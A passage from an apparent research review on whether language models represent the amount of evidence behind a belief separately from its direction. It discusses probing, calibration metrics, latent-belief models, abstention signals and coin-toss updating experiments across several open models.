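Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, controlled for wording by keeping the evidence identical and changing the question. Suppose researchers measure the effect of a school programme by comparing schools that have it with schools that don't. They must assume that, without the programme, results in both groups would have changed in parallel. Similar past trends in sixth-grade mathematics support this assumption for sixth-grade mathematics but leave it uncertain for ninth-grade mathematics.

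The evidence can favour an assumption, challenge it, address it without settling it, or concern a different question (the wrong target). The main test had 49 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the same evidence favoured or challenged the assumption in one prompt and had the wrong target in the other. A probe counted as recovering a pair only if it labelled both prompts correctly. Two reviewers who did not know the intended labels agreed with each other on 95 of the 98 prompts.

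Kong and Li trained linear probes on 144 other prompts, using the second-to-last layer's hidden state just before the answer. The probes recovered 21 pairs in Qwen2.5-7B, 21 in Qwen3-8B and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the controls for Qwen2.5. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over the three labels in the main test.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Pairs recovered, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
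| Probe, full prompt | 0.659 | 21 |
| Probe, evidence removed | 0.320 | 0 |
| Probe, evidence only | 0.498 | 0 |
| Probe, full prompt, new type of evidence | 0.673 | 21 |
| The model's highest-scoring answer | 0.434 | 4 |
| Classifier trained on the model's answer scores | 0.545 | 8 |
| Classifier using word and letter frequencies | 0.368 | 4 |

The zero for "evidence only" was guaranteed, because the two prompts in a pair are identical without the question. But the accuracy of 0.498 suggests that the evidence alone often revealed whether a result was favourable. With the evidence removed, accuracy fell to about chance, so the wording of the question did not reveal the label. The fourth row is the best sign that the probe generalises. For that test, Kong and Li removed all the training examples of the type of evidence being tested, such as evidence about parallel trends, and the probe did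 just as well.

Here, unlike in the clinical study, the hidden states beat the word classifier by a wide margin. But the result could still reflect word overlap between the evidence and the question. In the school example, "sixth-grade" appears in both the evidence and the question in one prompt but not in the other. Attention can detect such a match, but a classifier that adds up word frequencies over the whole prompt cannot easily do so. Many of the pairs involve subtler changes, but a baseline that measures word overlap would show how much of the result the overlap explains.

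A model has to determine whether evidence is relevant before counting it, because evidence about the wrong target adds nothing to s or r. The probes could partly distinguish (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the hidden states contain more information than whether the news is generally good or bad. But no prompt had more than one relevant piece of evidence, and the main test left out inconclusive evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model keeps a total. Kong and Li also did not edit the hidden states, and the model's own answers recovered only 4 pairs, so the model may make little use of the information the probes detect.

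### Words for certainty and evidence

Everyday words can show how strong a speaker's evidence is. Someone who says a book "may" be under the sofa has evidence that leaves that possibility open, while someone who says it "has to" be there has ruled out everywhere else. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, use a linguistic framework that separates two kinds of meaning in such expressions: the source of the information, which may be direct or indirect, and commitment, which is how certain the speaker is.

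Despite the title, the experiments tested the models' choice of words, not their hidden states. Eight open models had to choose the right expression in 150 stories. In one, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "must" be in the third, but if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others.

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose correctly 51 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 80 to 95 percent for models with 70 or 72 billion. A stricter score required a model to get both versions of a story right, which random guessing would do 25 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.7 percent. Qwen2-7B scored 2.4 percent, so it must have chosen the same kind of word in both versions nearly every time. All four model families were better with "must" than with "may". In a second experiment, on the verbs "know", "believe" and "doubt",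 models were better at reporting facts than beliefs.

Poor results like those of the smaller models are an unreliable guide to what a model represents, because a model might register that two boxes remain and still fail to choose "may". The larger models' good results do not demonstrate a separate record of evidence either. Ruling out a second box adds evidence, but it also raises the probability that the toy is in the third box from one half to one, and a model could choose between "may" and "must" from that probability alone.

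To separate the two, the stories would have to vary the evidence while keeping the probability at one half. For example, in one version nobody has looked for the toy, and in another eight witnesses saw it go into the blue box and eight saw it go into the green one. "May" is correct in both versions. As with Robin and the gate, the model would therefore also need a way to indicate that the evidence conflicts.

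### The mean and spread of a list of numbers

Lists of numbers avoid most of the problems that wording causes, and researchers can choose their statistical properties exactly. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

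Sarfati and colleagues then varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The hidden states formed two smooth curves, one for each quantity, which they call manifolds (a general term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts). The two curves looked perpendicular, but the caution about right angles applies here too.

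Linear probes told the nine means apart with 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. But a probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 worked progressively worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

The curvature also affected steering. When Sarfati and colleagues moved a hidden state in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predicted mean changed as intended, but the predicted spread became much too large along the way. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. They also tried to predict the hidden state for a new combination of mean and spread by adding the change for each, but the result did not match the real one. The model therefore represents both the mean and the spread, but not as independent parts that can be added together. A straight-line edit meant to change only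 the amount of evidence could have similar side effects.

The spread of the numbers is not the amount of evidence. A list with a standard deviation of 100 has about the same spread after 100 numbers as after 1,000, although the second list contains ten times as much evidence about the mean. If the standard deviation σ is known and all means are equally likely at the outset, then after n numbers

uncertainty about the mean = σ/√n

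spread of the prediction for the next number = σ × √(1 + 1/n)

With σ = 100, going from 100 numbers to 1,000 reduces the uncertainty about the mean from 10 to 3.2, but reduces the spread of the prediction only from 100.5 to 100.05. The spread stays wide because the numbers themselves vary, and more evidence does not remove that variation. If anything, a wide spread resembles disagreement among sources more than a lack of sources.

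Sarfati and colleagues tracked the model's predictions as the list of samples grew. At first the model spread its probability over all possible numbers, and later it settled on the correct bell curve. But because the prediction changed along with the number of samples, a probe could distinguish early hidden states from late ones even if those states held no record of the count.

They also made the mean jump from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, while the predicted spread first widened and then took about 300 numbers to return to normal. An observer who assumed a fixed distribution would average all the numbers and still predict a mean of only 500 after another 1,000. The model discounted the old numbers much faster, so the length of a list can overstate how much evidence the model is using.

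An experiment could vary only the number of samples by giving the model 200 labelled readings from two sensors, A and B, and having it predict the next reading from A. One prompt might have 50 readings from A and another 150, with the rest from B to keep the prompt's length constant. The researchers would shift and rescale A's readings to have the same mean and standard deviation in both prompts, so the ideal prediction would hardly change. They could also mark some of A's readings as faulty, to check that a probe tracked the number of usable samples and not the number of times the letter A appeared.

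### Counting documents in the training data

For claims that a model learned in training, s and r are usually unknown, but some developers publish their training data. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated the counts for 12 disputed medical claims in the public collections Dolma, C4 and RedPajama. They searched for documents in which two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared within 200 characters of each other. They then used GPT-4o to classify a sample of up to 100 documents per claim as for the claim, against it or unclear.

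The table gives six of the results for Dolma, the training data for the OLMo model. The numbers of opposing documents follow from the other two figures, and the last column applies the three-to-one rule.

| Subject of the claim | Share in support | Supporting documents (s) | Opposing documents (r) | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 330 | 7,900 | refuted |
| 5G and COVID | 13% | 7,000 | 47,000 | refuted |
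| Masks and oxygen levels | 29% | 390 | 950 | contested |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 46,000 | 100,000 | contested |
| Gerson therapy and cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 6,600 | contested |
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% | 330 | 170 | contested |

By this count, 7 of the 12 claims are contested in Dolma and 5 are refuted. The claim that vaccines cause autism is among the contested ones, although medical research has refuted it. Most of the supporting text came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Weighting the documents by quality would move many of these claims towards "refuted". Jia and colleagues also found many duplicates, so there are fewer independent sources than documents.

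They then asked several models about each claim, once neutrally ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and once with a leading question that assumed the claim was true ("How does X cause Y?"). The general-purpose models supported the claims in 10 percent of replies to the neutral question and 31 percent of replies to the leading one. How far the models endorsed a claim correlated at 0.28 with the share of documents supporting it and at −0.20 with the raw number of supporting documents.

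With only 12 claims, both figures could easily be due to chance. The pattern is still what we would expect if endorsement depends on the balance of evidence, since a large s means little when r is larger. It doesn't show whether the models also represent the total, s + r, because Jia and colleagues did not compare the models' replies with that total, and they measured whether a model endorsed a claim, not how confident it was.

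The same work has a clearer result on the amount of evidence, from a task with little opposing evidence. Models had to expand abbreviations from clinical notes, and their accuracy on each abbreviation correlated at 0.56 to 0.72 with the estimated number of training documents that used it in the right sense. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared with that meaning in only 12 Dolma documents, and every open model failed on it. More evidence makes a correct answer more likely here, but nearly all of it supports the same answer, so adding evidence changes the direction of belief as well as the amount of evidence.

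The disputed claims are a better comparison. The claims about vaccines and autism and about masks and oxygen levels have almost the same balance in Dolma, but the first has about 110 times as many relevant documents. If OLMo's hidden states reflect the amount of evidence, a probe trained on other claims to read that amount should give these two very different values. OLMo's familiarity with the subjects could produce the same difference, because people write more about vaccines.

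Comparing the same claim across collections would keep the wording and subject fixed. Support for Gerson therapy, a diet-based alternative cancer treatment, is 52 percent in Dolma and 50 percent in C4, but Dolma has about 46 times as many relevant documents. The existing models trained on these collections differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Researchers could instead train two copies of a small model on the same general text, adding many independent documents about the therapy to one copy's data and a few to the other's, with both sets split evenly between supporting and opposing documents. They could also add neutral documents about the therapy to the second copy's data, so that the therapy comes up equally often in both.

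## Stated confidence, calibration and the case for a single degree of belief

Most people who use a language model cannot inspect its hidden states, so they have to go by how confident it says it is. Researchers usually judge such statements by their calibration. A common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that proved right:

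ECE = sum over bins of (share of all predictions in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

### What calibration leaves out

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50 percent to 100 claims that nobody has examined and to 100 contested claims, and half the claims in each group are true. All 200 predictions fall into one bin, where the stated probability matches the share of true claims, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The model gets this perfect result whether or not it represents unexamined and contested claims differently inside. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), is 0.25 in both cases. No score based only on probabilities and outcomes can distinguish the two cases.

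If 40 of the unexamined claims and 60 of the contested ones are true, a model that assigns 50 percent to every claim still has an ECE of zero, because the two errors cancel within the bin. A model that assigns 40 percent to the first group and 60 percent to the second has a better Brier score, 0.24 instead of 0.25, but the improvement comes from getting the direction of belief right.

New evidence can reveal that a model has merged belief direction with strength of evidence, but only if researchers check cases with little and much prior evidence separately. Suppose 100 coins have each landed heads once in 2 tosses, another 100 have each landed heads 50 times in 100, and every coin then lands heads once more. If every bias was equally likely at the outset, about 60 coins in the first group and 50 in the second should land heads on the next toss. A model that assigns every coin a 55 percent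 chance of heads is calibrated across all 200, but its estimate is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

A probe can improve calibration without getting better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93 percent were right 70 percent of the time, and those at about 75 percent were right 44 percent of the time. A probe trained to predict correctness cut expected calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044, but it ranked right forecasts above wrong ones only about as well as the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758). Converting a stated 93 percent to 70 and a stated 75 percent to 44 would correct much of the miscalibration without looking inside the model.

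In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.783 compared with 0.691. That model's hidden states contain information that its stated confidence lacks, but this information is still about whether the forecast is right.

### One number behind sixteen answers

The best case for a single degree of belief comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat belief as a latent variable, a number z between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly but that a statistical model can infer from behaviour. Each case, such as a patient, has its own z. For yes-or-no decision j,

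log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z)

with a separate α and β for each decision. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to choose either option when the log-odds of z equal −α/β. When the model states a probability, the figure varies at random around z. The method also assumes that the answers about a case are independent once z is known, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

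Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf, judging from the transcript so far
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

For each case, each of nine language models gave 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two multiple-choice ratings of how likely the claim was, and 13 decisions. One decision was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve used four thresholds, each expressed in three ways. For example, a prompt could tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least one third, offer a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise, or state that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy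 person. Someone who maximises expected points would make the same choice under all three.

To test the method, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions on new cases, then did the reverse. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined.

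They then gave each case a second latent number, which could push any decision or rating up or down, and refitted all 27 combinations of model and domain. The predictions were almost exactly as good as before.

This result counts against at least one way in which the amount of evidence could affect behaviour. Many people would rather bet on Keynes's urn with known contents than on the unknown one, although the probability is the same. A general dislike of bets would only change α, and weaker models did tend to require a higher probability for a bet than for an equivalent instruction. But a dislike specific to bets on poorly evidenced claims would vary from case to case. A second latent number could capture that variation, though Smolin and Wilder found no sign that they needed one.

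### Decisions for which a probability is enough

All 16 outputs concern one yes-or-no fact and a fixed body of evidence, so the decisions require only a probability. Someone offered the two-to-one bet should accept it whenever the probability exceeds one third, whether the counts are (0, 0) or (8, 8). A model that represented the total and decided rationally would therefore still fit a single z, because a second latent number can only pick up something that affects the outputs.

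The cases also limit what the test could find. The kidney profiles all use the same twelve-item template, which includes age, blood pressure history and body mass index, so the amount of evidence hardly varies from patient to patient. It probably varies more in Werewolf, where one example transcript stops after a single player has spoken.

A choice about whether to gather more evidence would be more revealing. For example, a model could be offered a bet that gains one point if a coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails, with the option of giving up some points to see one toss first. For a coin at (1, 1), seeing a head would raise the probability of heads to 0.6 and make the bet worth 0.2 points, while after a tail the model should decline the bet. The two outcomes are equally likely, so seeing the toss is worth 0.1 points. For a coin at (50, 50), it is worth only about 0.005 points.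 Both coins have the same probability of heads, so a single z cannot explain why a model would give up points to see a toss of one but not the other. Smolin and Wilder likewise name tasks beyond one-off decisions as the next step. Other possible tests are whether the model declines to answer and how far its estimate moves given new evidence.

Another of their experiments suggests a further possible second quantity, the spread between runs. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about each case five times and gave five separate probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The reasoning might be more likely to reach different conclusions when there is little evidence, in which case the spread between runs would partly reflect the amount of evidence. Smolin and Wilder did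 not compare the spread with the amount of evidence.

### Signals of confidence that come apart

If one degree of belief determined everything a model does, then its stated confidence, its token probabilities and a probe's reading should rise and fall together, apart from noise and differences of scale. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence against this by comparing the answers of two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes. On simple factual claims, GPT-J's own answers were 50 percent accurate and the probe's 71 percent. On most datasets, however, model and probe usually disagreed only when one of them was uncertain, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. In four of six comparisons, a weighted average of the two was more accurate than either, so each had some information that the other lacked.

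Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes on Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it stated when asked only to rate itself. On new questions, the first probe explained 55 percent of the variation and the second explained 85 percent. The cosine between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the model keeps the two signals separate. As with the clinical evidence grades, the near-right angle is weak evidence for separation, and here the two probes were also trained on different prompts.

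Their other results are more informative. When they computed the directions for accuracy and stated confidence from differences of averages instead of probes, the cosine between them reached 0.26 if the model only rated itself, but fell as low as −0.63 if it also solved the problem. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B rated its confidence on maths problems without solving them, steering along the confidence direction raised its average stated confidence from 45 to 86 percent, and steering the other way lowered it to 18 percent. When models had to answer and rate themselves together, stronger steering of confidence reduced accuracy more, so the two signals are not fully independent in practice.

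Neither semantic entropy nor success rate measures the amount of evidence, so neither can distinguish guessing from strong evidence for two answers. A model could succeed 25 times in 50 in either case.

### Confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

Abstention, which was not among Smolin and Wilder's sixteen outputs, seems to involve something besides the probability of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence without telling them what would follow. A later prompt showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

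Stated confidence predicted whether a model would abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across eight models, including reasoning models such as Gemini Flash 3. Token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. For the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

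Hidden states in Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. Just after the answer, before the prompt about abstaining appeared, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran then took the direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering along the remainder towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so the remaining signal affects behaviour.

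This is good evidence for a second signal, but the signal looks more like a decision than a measure of evidence. The readings fell into two distinct clusters, and the smaller held 15.7 percent of the trials, close to the 15.3 percent in which the model abstained. A measure of evidence should vary more gradually, and it should be partly readable before the answer begins, as the difference between known and unknown questions was in other models. Here a probe on the end of the question predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. Kumaran describes token probabilities as a signal of "answer evidence", but they too are probabilities and not counts.

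The questions had no known s or r, so the experiment could not directly test whether the abstention signal reflects the amount of evidence. A follow-up could compare unexamined and contested claims to which the model gives the same probability. The signal should differ between the two kinds of claim if it reflects the amount of evidence, but not if it reflects caution about being wrong.

### Four signals in one conversation

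In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four signals as a user replied to a model's answer. The first two were the model's stated confidence and the average probability of the answer's tokens. The third came from a probe that was trained to predict whether first answers were correct and then kept fixed. The fourth, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions.

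| User's reply | Stated confidence | Token probability | Correctness probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Tran argues that these measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence, because when the user merely asks again, one falls while two others rise. Differences of scale cannot explain movements in opposite directions. At least some of the measures must respond to something else, such as the length of the conversation or the ease of repeating an answer.

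The table also allows a rough check of whether any of the four signals tracks the amount of evidence. Such a signal should stay the same in the first row, where the user asks again and adds no evidence. It should rise in the last two rows, where the user names an answer, because this is testimony whether it supports or opposes the model's own answer. None of the four signals fits this pattern. Stated confidence falls in every row. Token probability rises most when the user adds no evidence, and the probe rises as much when the user asks again as when the user agrees. P(True) stays the same in the first row, but it drops when the user argues for a wrong answer, as a measure of direction would. The check is imperfect because each signal concerns the model's current answer, which may have changed between turns.

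The pattern in the table is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. For example, the probe's output rose even when the model kept a wrong answer, but on questions outside the probe's training data, this result held only for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and not for four other models. The disagreement between signals was more general. The strongest current models may show less disagreement, since Tran's main models have at most 14 billion parameters, and Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models are the least coherent.

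Ambiguity is another candidate for a separate signal. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports steering Llama-3.3-70B along a direction for ambiguity. In some settings, this improved calibration more than steering along most of 20 random directions did, but the advantage was not consistent across datasets and ways of asking for confidence. Ambiguity also differs from strength of evidence. It concerns how many readings a question has, so "Who won the cup?" is ambiguous however much evidence there is about every cup.

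### Asking for two numbers

Researchers could ask a model for the strength of its evidence as well as a probability. This differs from the "second-order prediction" that *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) recommends, in which a model writes out its probability instead of leaving users to infer it from token probabilities. That method still produces one number, whereas a second-order probability is usually a distribution over possible probabilities, like the Beta distribution for a coin's bias.

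In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) try to obtain such a distribution from a language model. Their system proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them and looks for results that shift the model's beliefs. To measure a belief, it asks the model n times whether a hypothesis is true. If k replies are "true", the belief is a Beta distribution with k as the support count and n − k as the opposition count.

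In this original version, the researchers choose the total number of replies, so the total doesn't measure the model's evidence. They used 30 replies with GPT-4o, so an even split gives counts of (15, 15) whether the hypothesis is unexamined or contested. The split also depends on the sampling temperature. The system drew these replies at a temperature of 0.7, which raises a 75 percent probability of "true" to about 83 percent.

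A revision from February 2026 addresses the first problem. The model now replies with "definitely false", "maybe false", "uncertain", "maybe true" or "definitely true", which count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, or with "cannot comment". Agarwal and colleagues intend "uncertain" for balanced evidence and "cannot comment" for a lack of evidence. If "cannot comment" adds nothing to the counts, 30 replies of "uncertain" give (15, 15), with a standard deviation of 0.09. Six replies of "uncertain" and 24 of "cannot comment" give (3, 3), with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.17.

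The experiment about Robin and the gate lacked this kind of option. But the revision reports no test of whether models use it as intended, and a model that had merged the two states could still choose between the phrases based on how a hypothesis is worded. Even if the choice is reliable, the total is a count of replies, and 30 replies could rest on one document or on thousands.

In an example from the revision, GPT-4o gave the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan a probability of 0.96. After reading 25 facts in favour and 25 against, it gave 0.51. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it ignored its strong prior belief. But 0.51 is too low only if the 0.96 rested on a great deal of evidence, and the probability alone doesn't show whether it did. Their own method gives 0.74 by adding the counts of replies from before and after the model read the facts. Each set has 30 replies,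 so the method gives the old belief and the new facts equal weight.

The revision also lets researchers multiply the new counts by an "evidence weight". Suppose all 30 earlier replies were "true" and the 30 later ones split evenly. A weight of 1 gives 0.74, a weight of 0.2 gives 0.89, and a weight of 5 gives 0.58. The researchers have to supply this weight themselves, whereas a measure of the model's strength of evidence would provide it.

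Ranges can also express two quantities. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) draws on a tradition that represents uncertainty as a set of plausible distributions, where a large set indicates ignorance. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes language models that assign belief to sets of tokens as well as to single tokens. Such a model could put most of its belief on "yes or no" without dividing it between the two, like the mass on "true or false" in Dempster–Shafer theory. Both proposals could produce systems that report ignorance, but building a model to output a second quantity does not show whether an ordinary transformer already has one.

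Experimenters could ask an ordinary model for a 90 percent range for a coin's chance of heads. If every bias is equally likely at the outset, the range should be about 0.05 to 0.95 before any flips and 0.42 to 0.58 after 50 heads and 50 tails. A model could get these right by applying a textbook formula to counts in the prompt, so the experiment would be more informative with rates the model learned about in training, such as how often each of two drugs causes the same side effect when one has been studied in many more trials.

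## How firmly a belief is held when new evidence arrives

How far new evidence moves a belief is the most direct sign of how much evidence is already behind it. One of the two coins landed heads once in 2 tosses, and the other 50 times in 100. If each then lands heads in 12 of 16 more tosses, a forecaster who started by treating every bias as equally likely raises the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.70 for the first coin, but only to 0.53 for the second.

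This test uses only a model's answers, so it doesn't require guessing how hidden states might encode the amount of evidence. It also covers behaviour missing from the decisions that Smolin and Wilder explained with a single degree of belief. The test alone can't show that a model stores the amount of evidence, since a transformer can recalculate it from the prompt.

### Earlier coin-toss studies

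Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had models generate long sequences of coin tosses and used them to measure the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias. Aswadi and colleagues later did the same with their small coin model. The tosses a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not change its prediction. After 50 real tosses, most of the models tested met this requirement over 25 generated tosses, but violations were more frequent over 100. As the number of real tosses grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than an ideal observer's.

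Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models 100 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75 to 25 percent halfway through. The models' predictions resembled those of an observer who multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new toss. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, so older tosses counted for less. In a long sequence, such an observer's total count settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is about 1.4 tosses for the lowest value and 11 for the highest. But some discounting is reasonable when a coin's bias changes, and these models might discount old tosses less with a fixed coin.

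*BayesBench* (2026) showed models tosses of coins with a fixed probability of heads, one toss per turn, for up to 100 tosses. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a less controlled version of the test, which measured how far 16 pieces of scientific evidence moved a model's log-odds for a hypothesis. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the odds in favour of the truth rose by a factor of about 2.7, and for Claude Opus 5 by about 1.4. A small change could mean that the model held its original belief firmly or that it treated the new evidence as weak. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the old evidence as well as the new.

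### Measuring the weight of a belief

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, did this with coin tosses in nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. (The same four researchers wrote *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*) They produced beliefs about the coin in six ways:

- A record lists every toss in order.
- A summary gives only the number of heads, the number of tails and the total.
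- A told rate is a source's report of the chance of heads, along with the source's past accuracy.
- An instruction tells the model to assume a particular chance of heads.
- Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model processes a record.
- A transplant copies hidden states from the end of a long record into a short one.

They then measured each belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next outcome in the text. The estimate is the model's answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses (the expected-count question) or how probable heads is on the next toss (the next-toss question). An ideal observer's responses would all imply the same probability of heads.

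Next, they added the same new tosses to every prompt, usually sixteen with either 4 or 12 heads, and fitted the equation

new prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ is the share in the new tosses. The slope a measures how much the old evidence still matters, and S measures the effect of the new tosses. With m new tosses, the weight of the belief is

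w = m × a/S

The weight is the number of new tosses the old belief counts for. For an ideal observer, it equals s + r, the number of old tosses. The table gives this observer's predictions after 64 old tosses and 16 new ones.

| Old record | After 4 heads in 16 new tosses | After 12 heads in 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 64 | 0.256 | 0.354 |
| 48 heads in 64 | 0.646 | 0.744 |

Raising the share of heads in the old record from 25 to 75 percent increases the prediction by 0.390, so a = 0.390/0.5 = 0.78. The same change in the new tosses increases it by 0.098, so S = 0.195. The weight is therefore 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64. For a record of 8 tosses, a falls to 0.31 and S rises to 0.62, which gives a weight of 8.

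A model that squeezes all its probabilities towards one half reduces a and S by the same factor, so its weight stays the same. A low weight can still occur either because the model undervalues the old tosses or because it overvalues the new ones.

### What 64 tosses were worth

The table gives the weight of 64 tosses in each model. The correct value is always 64.

| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
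|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Some of the figures near 64 are coincidences. On the expected-count question, Llama gave a summary of 64 tosses about the right weight, but in a related test it gave a summary of 8 tosses the weight of 71 tosses.

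The amount of evidence did have some effect. Under the next-toss question, all six models that Li and colleagues ran on their own machines gave more weight to a record of 64 tosses than to a record of 8. The weights were 32 and 6 in Qwen3-8B, for example, and 28 and 1 in Qwen3.8-27B. The effect was less consistent with summaries. Raising the stated total from 8 to 64 lowered the weight from 24 to 19 in Llama but raised it from 8 to 108 in Qwen3.8-27B.

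If a model had one internal tally, a record and its summary should also have the same weight. Li and colleagues tested this without the equation by pairing records and summaries of 64 tosses that produced nearly the same next-toss estimate. The same sixteen new tosses then moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record in four of the six models, and 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary in Qwen3.8-27B. The shifts were about equal only in Qwen3-32B, but under the expected-count question that model gave the summary about five times the weight of the record.

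The form of the evidence also determined which measure reflected its direction. In Llama, the continuation followed the share of heads in a 64-toss record with a slope of 0.74, while the expected-count estimate followed it with a slope of only 0.02. When the model was told the rate instead, the rate had almost no effect on the continuation (0.01) and a nearly full effect on the estimate (0.99). This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues, who measured only continuations, found that tosses in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias.

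The weight Llama gave to a rate it had been told depended on the question, even when the evidence was identical. It did not revise the rate at all after sixteen tosses when asked for an expected count, but treated the rate as worth 54 tosses when asked about the next toss. Layout also changed the weight Qwen3.8-27B gave to earlier evidence. In its continuations, a record of 64 tosses was worth 21 when the new tosses began on a separate line and 111 when they continued the record's line. The record was the same in both cases, so neither figure can be a direct reading of a stored total.

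A prompt with no evidence about the coin should produce the belief that is easiest to change. If every bias is equally likely, that starting belief is worth 2 tosses. In Llama's expected-count estimate, it was worth 887, so the model's belief was much harder to change before any tosses than after 64. The starting belief was worth 8 tosses in Qwen3-32B and 7 in Qwen3.8-27B.

### Written counts and proprietary models

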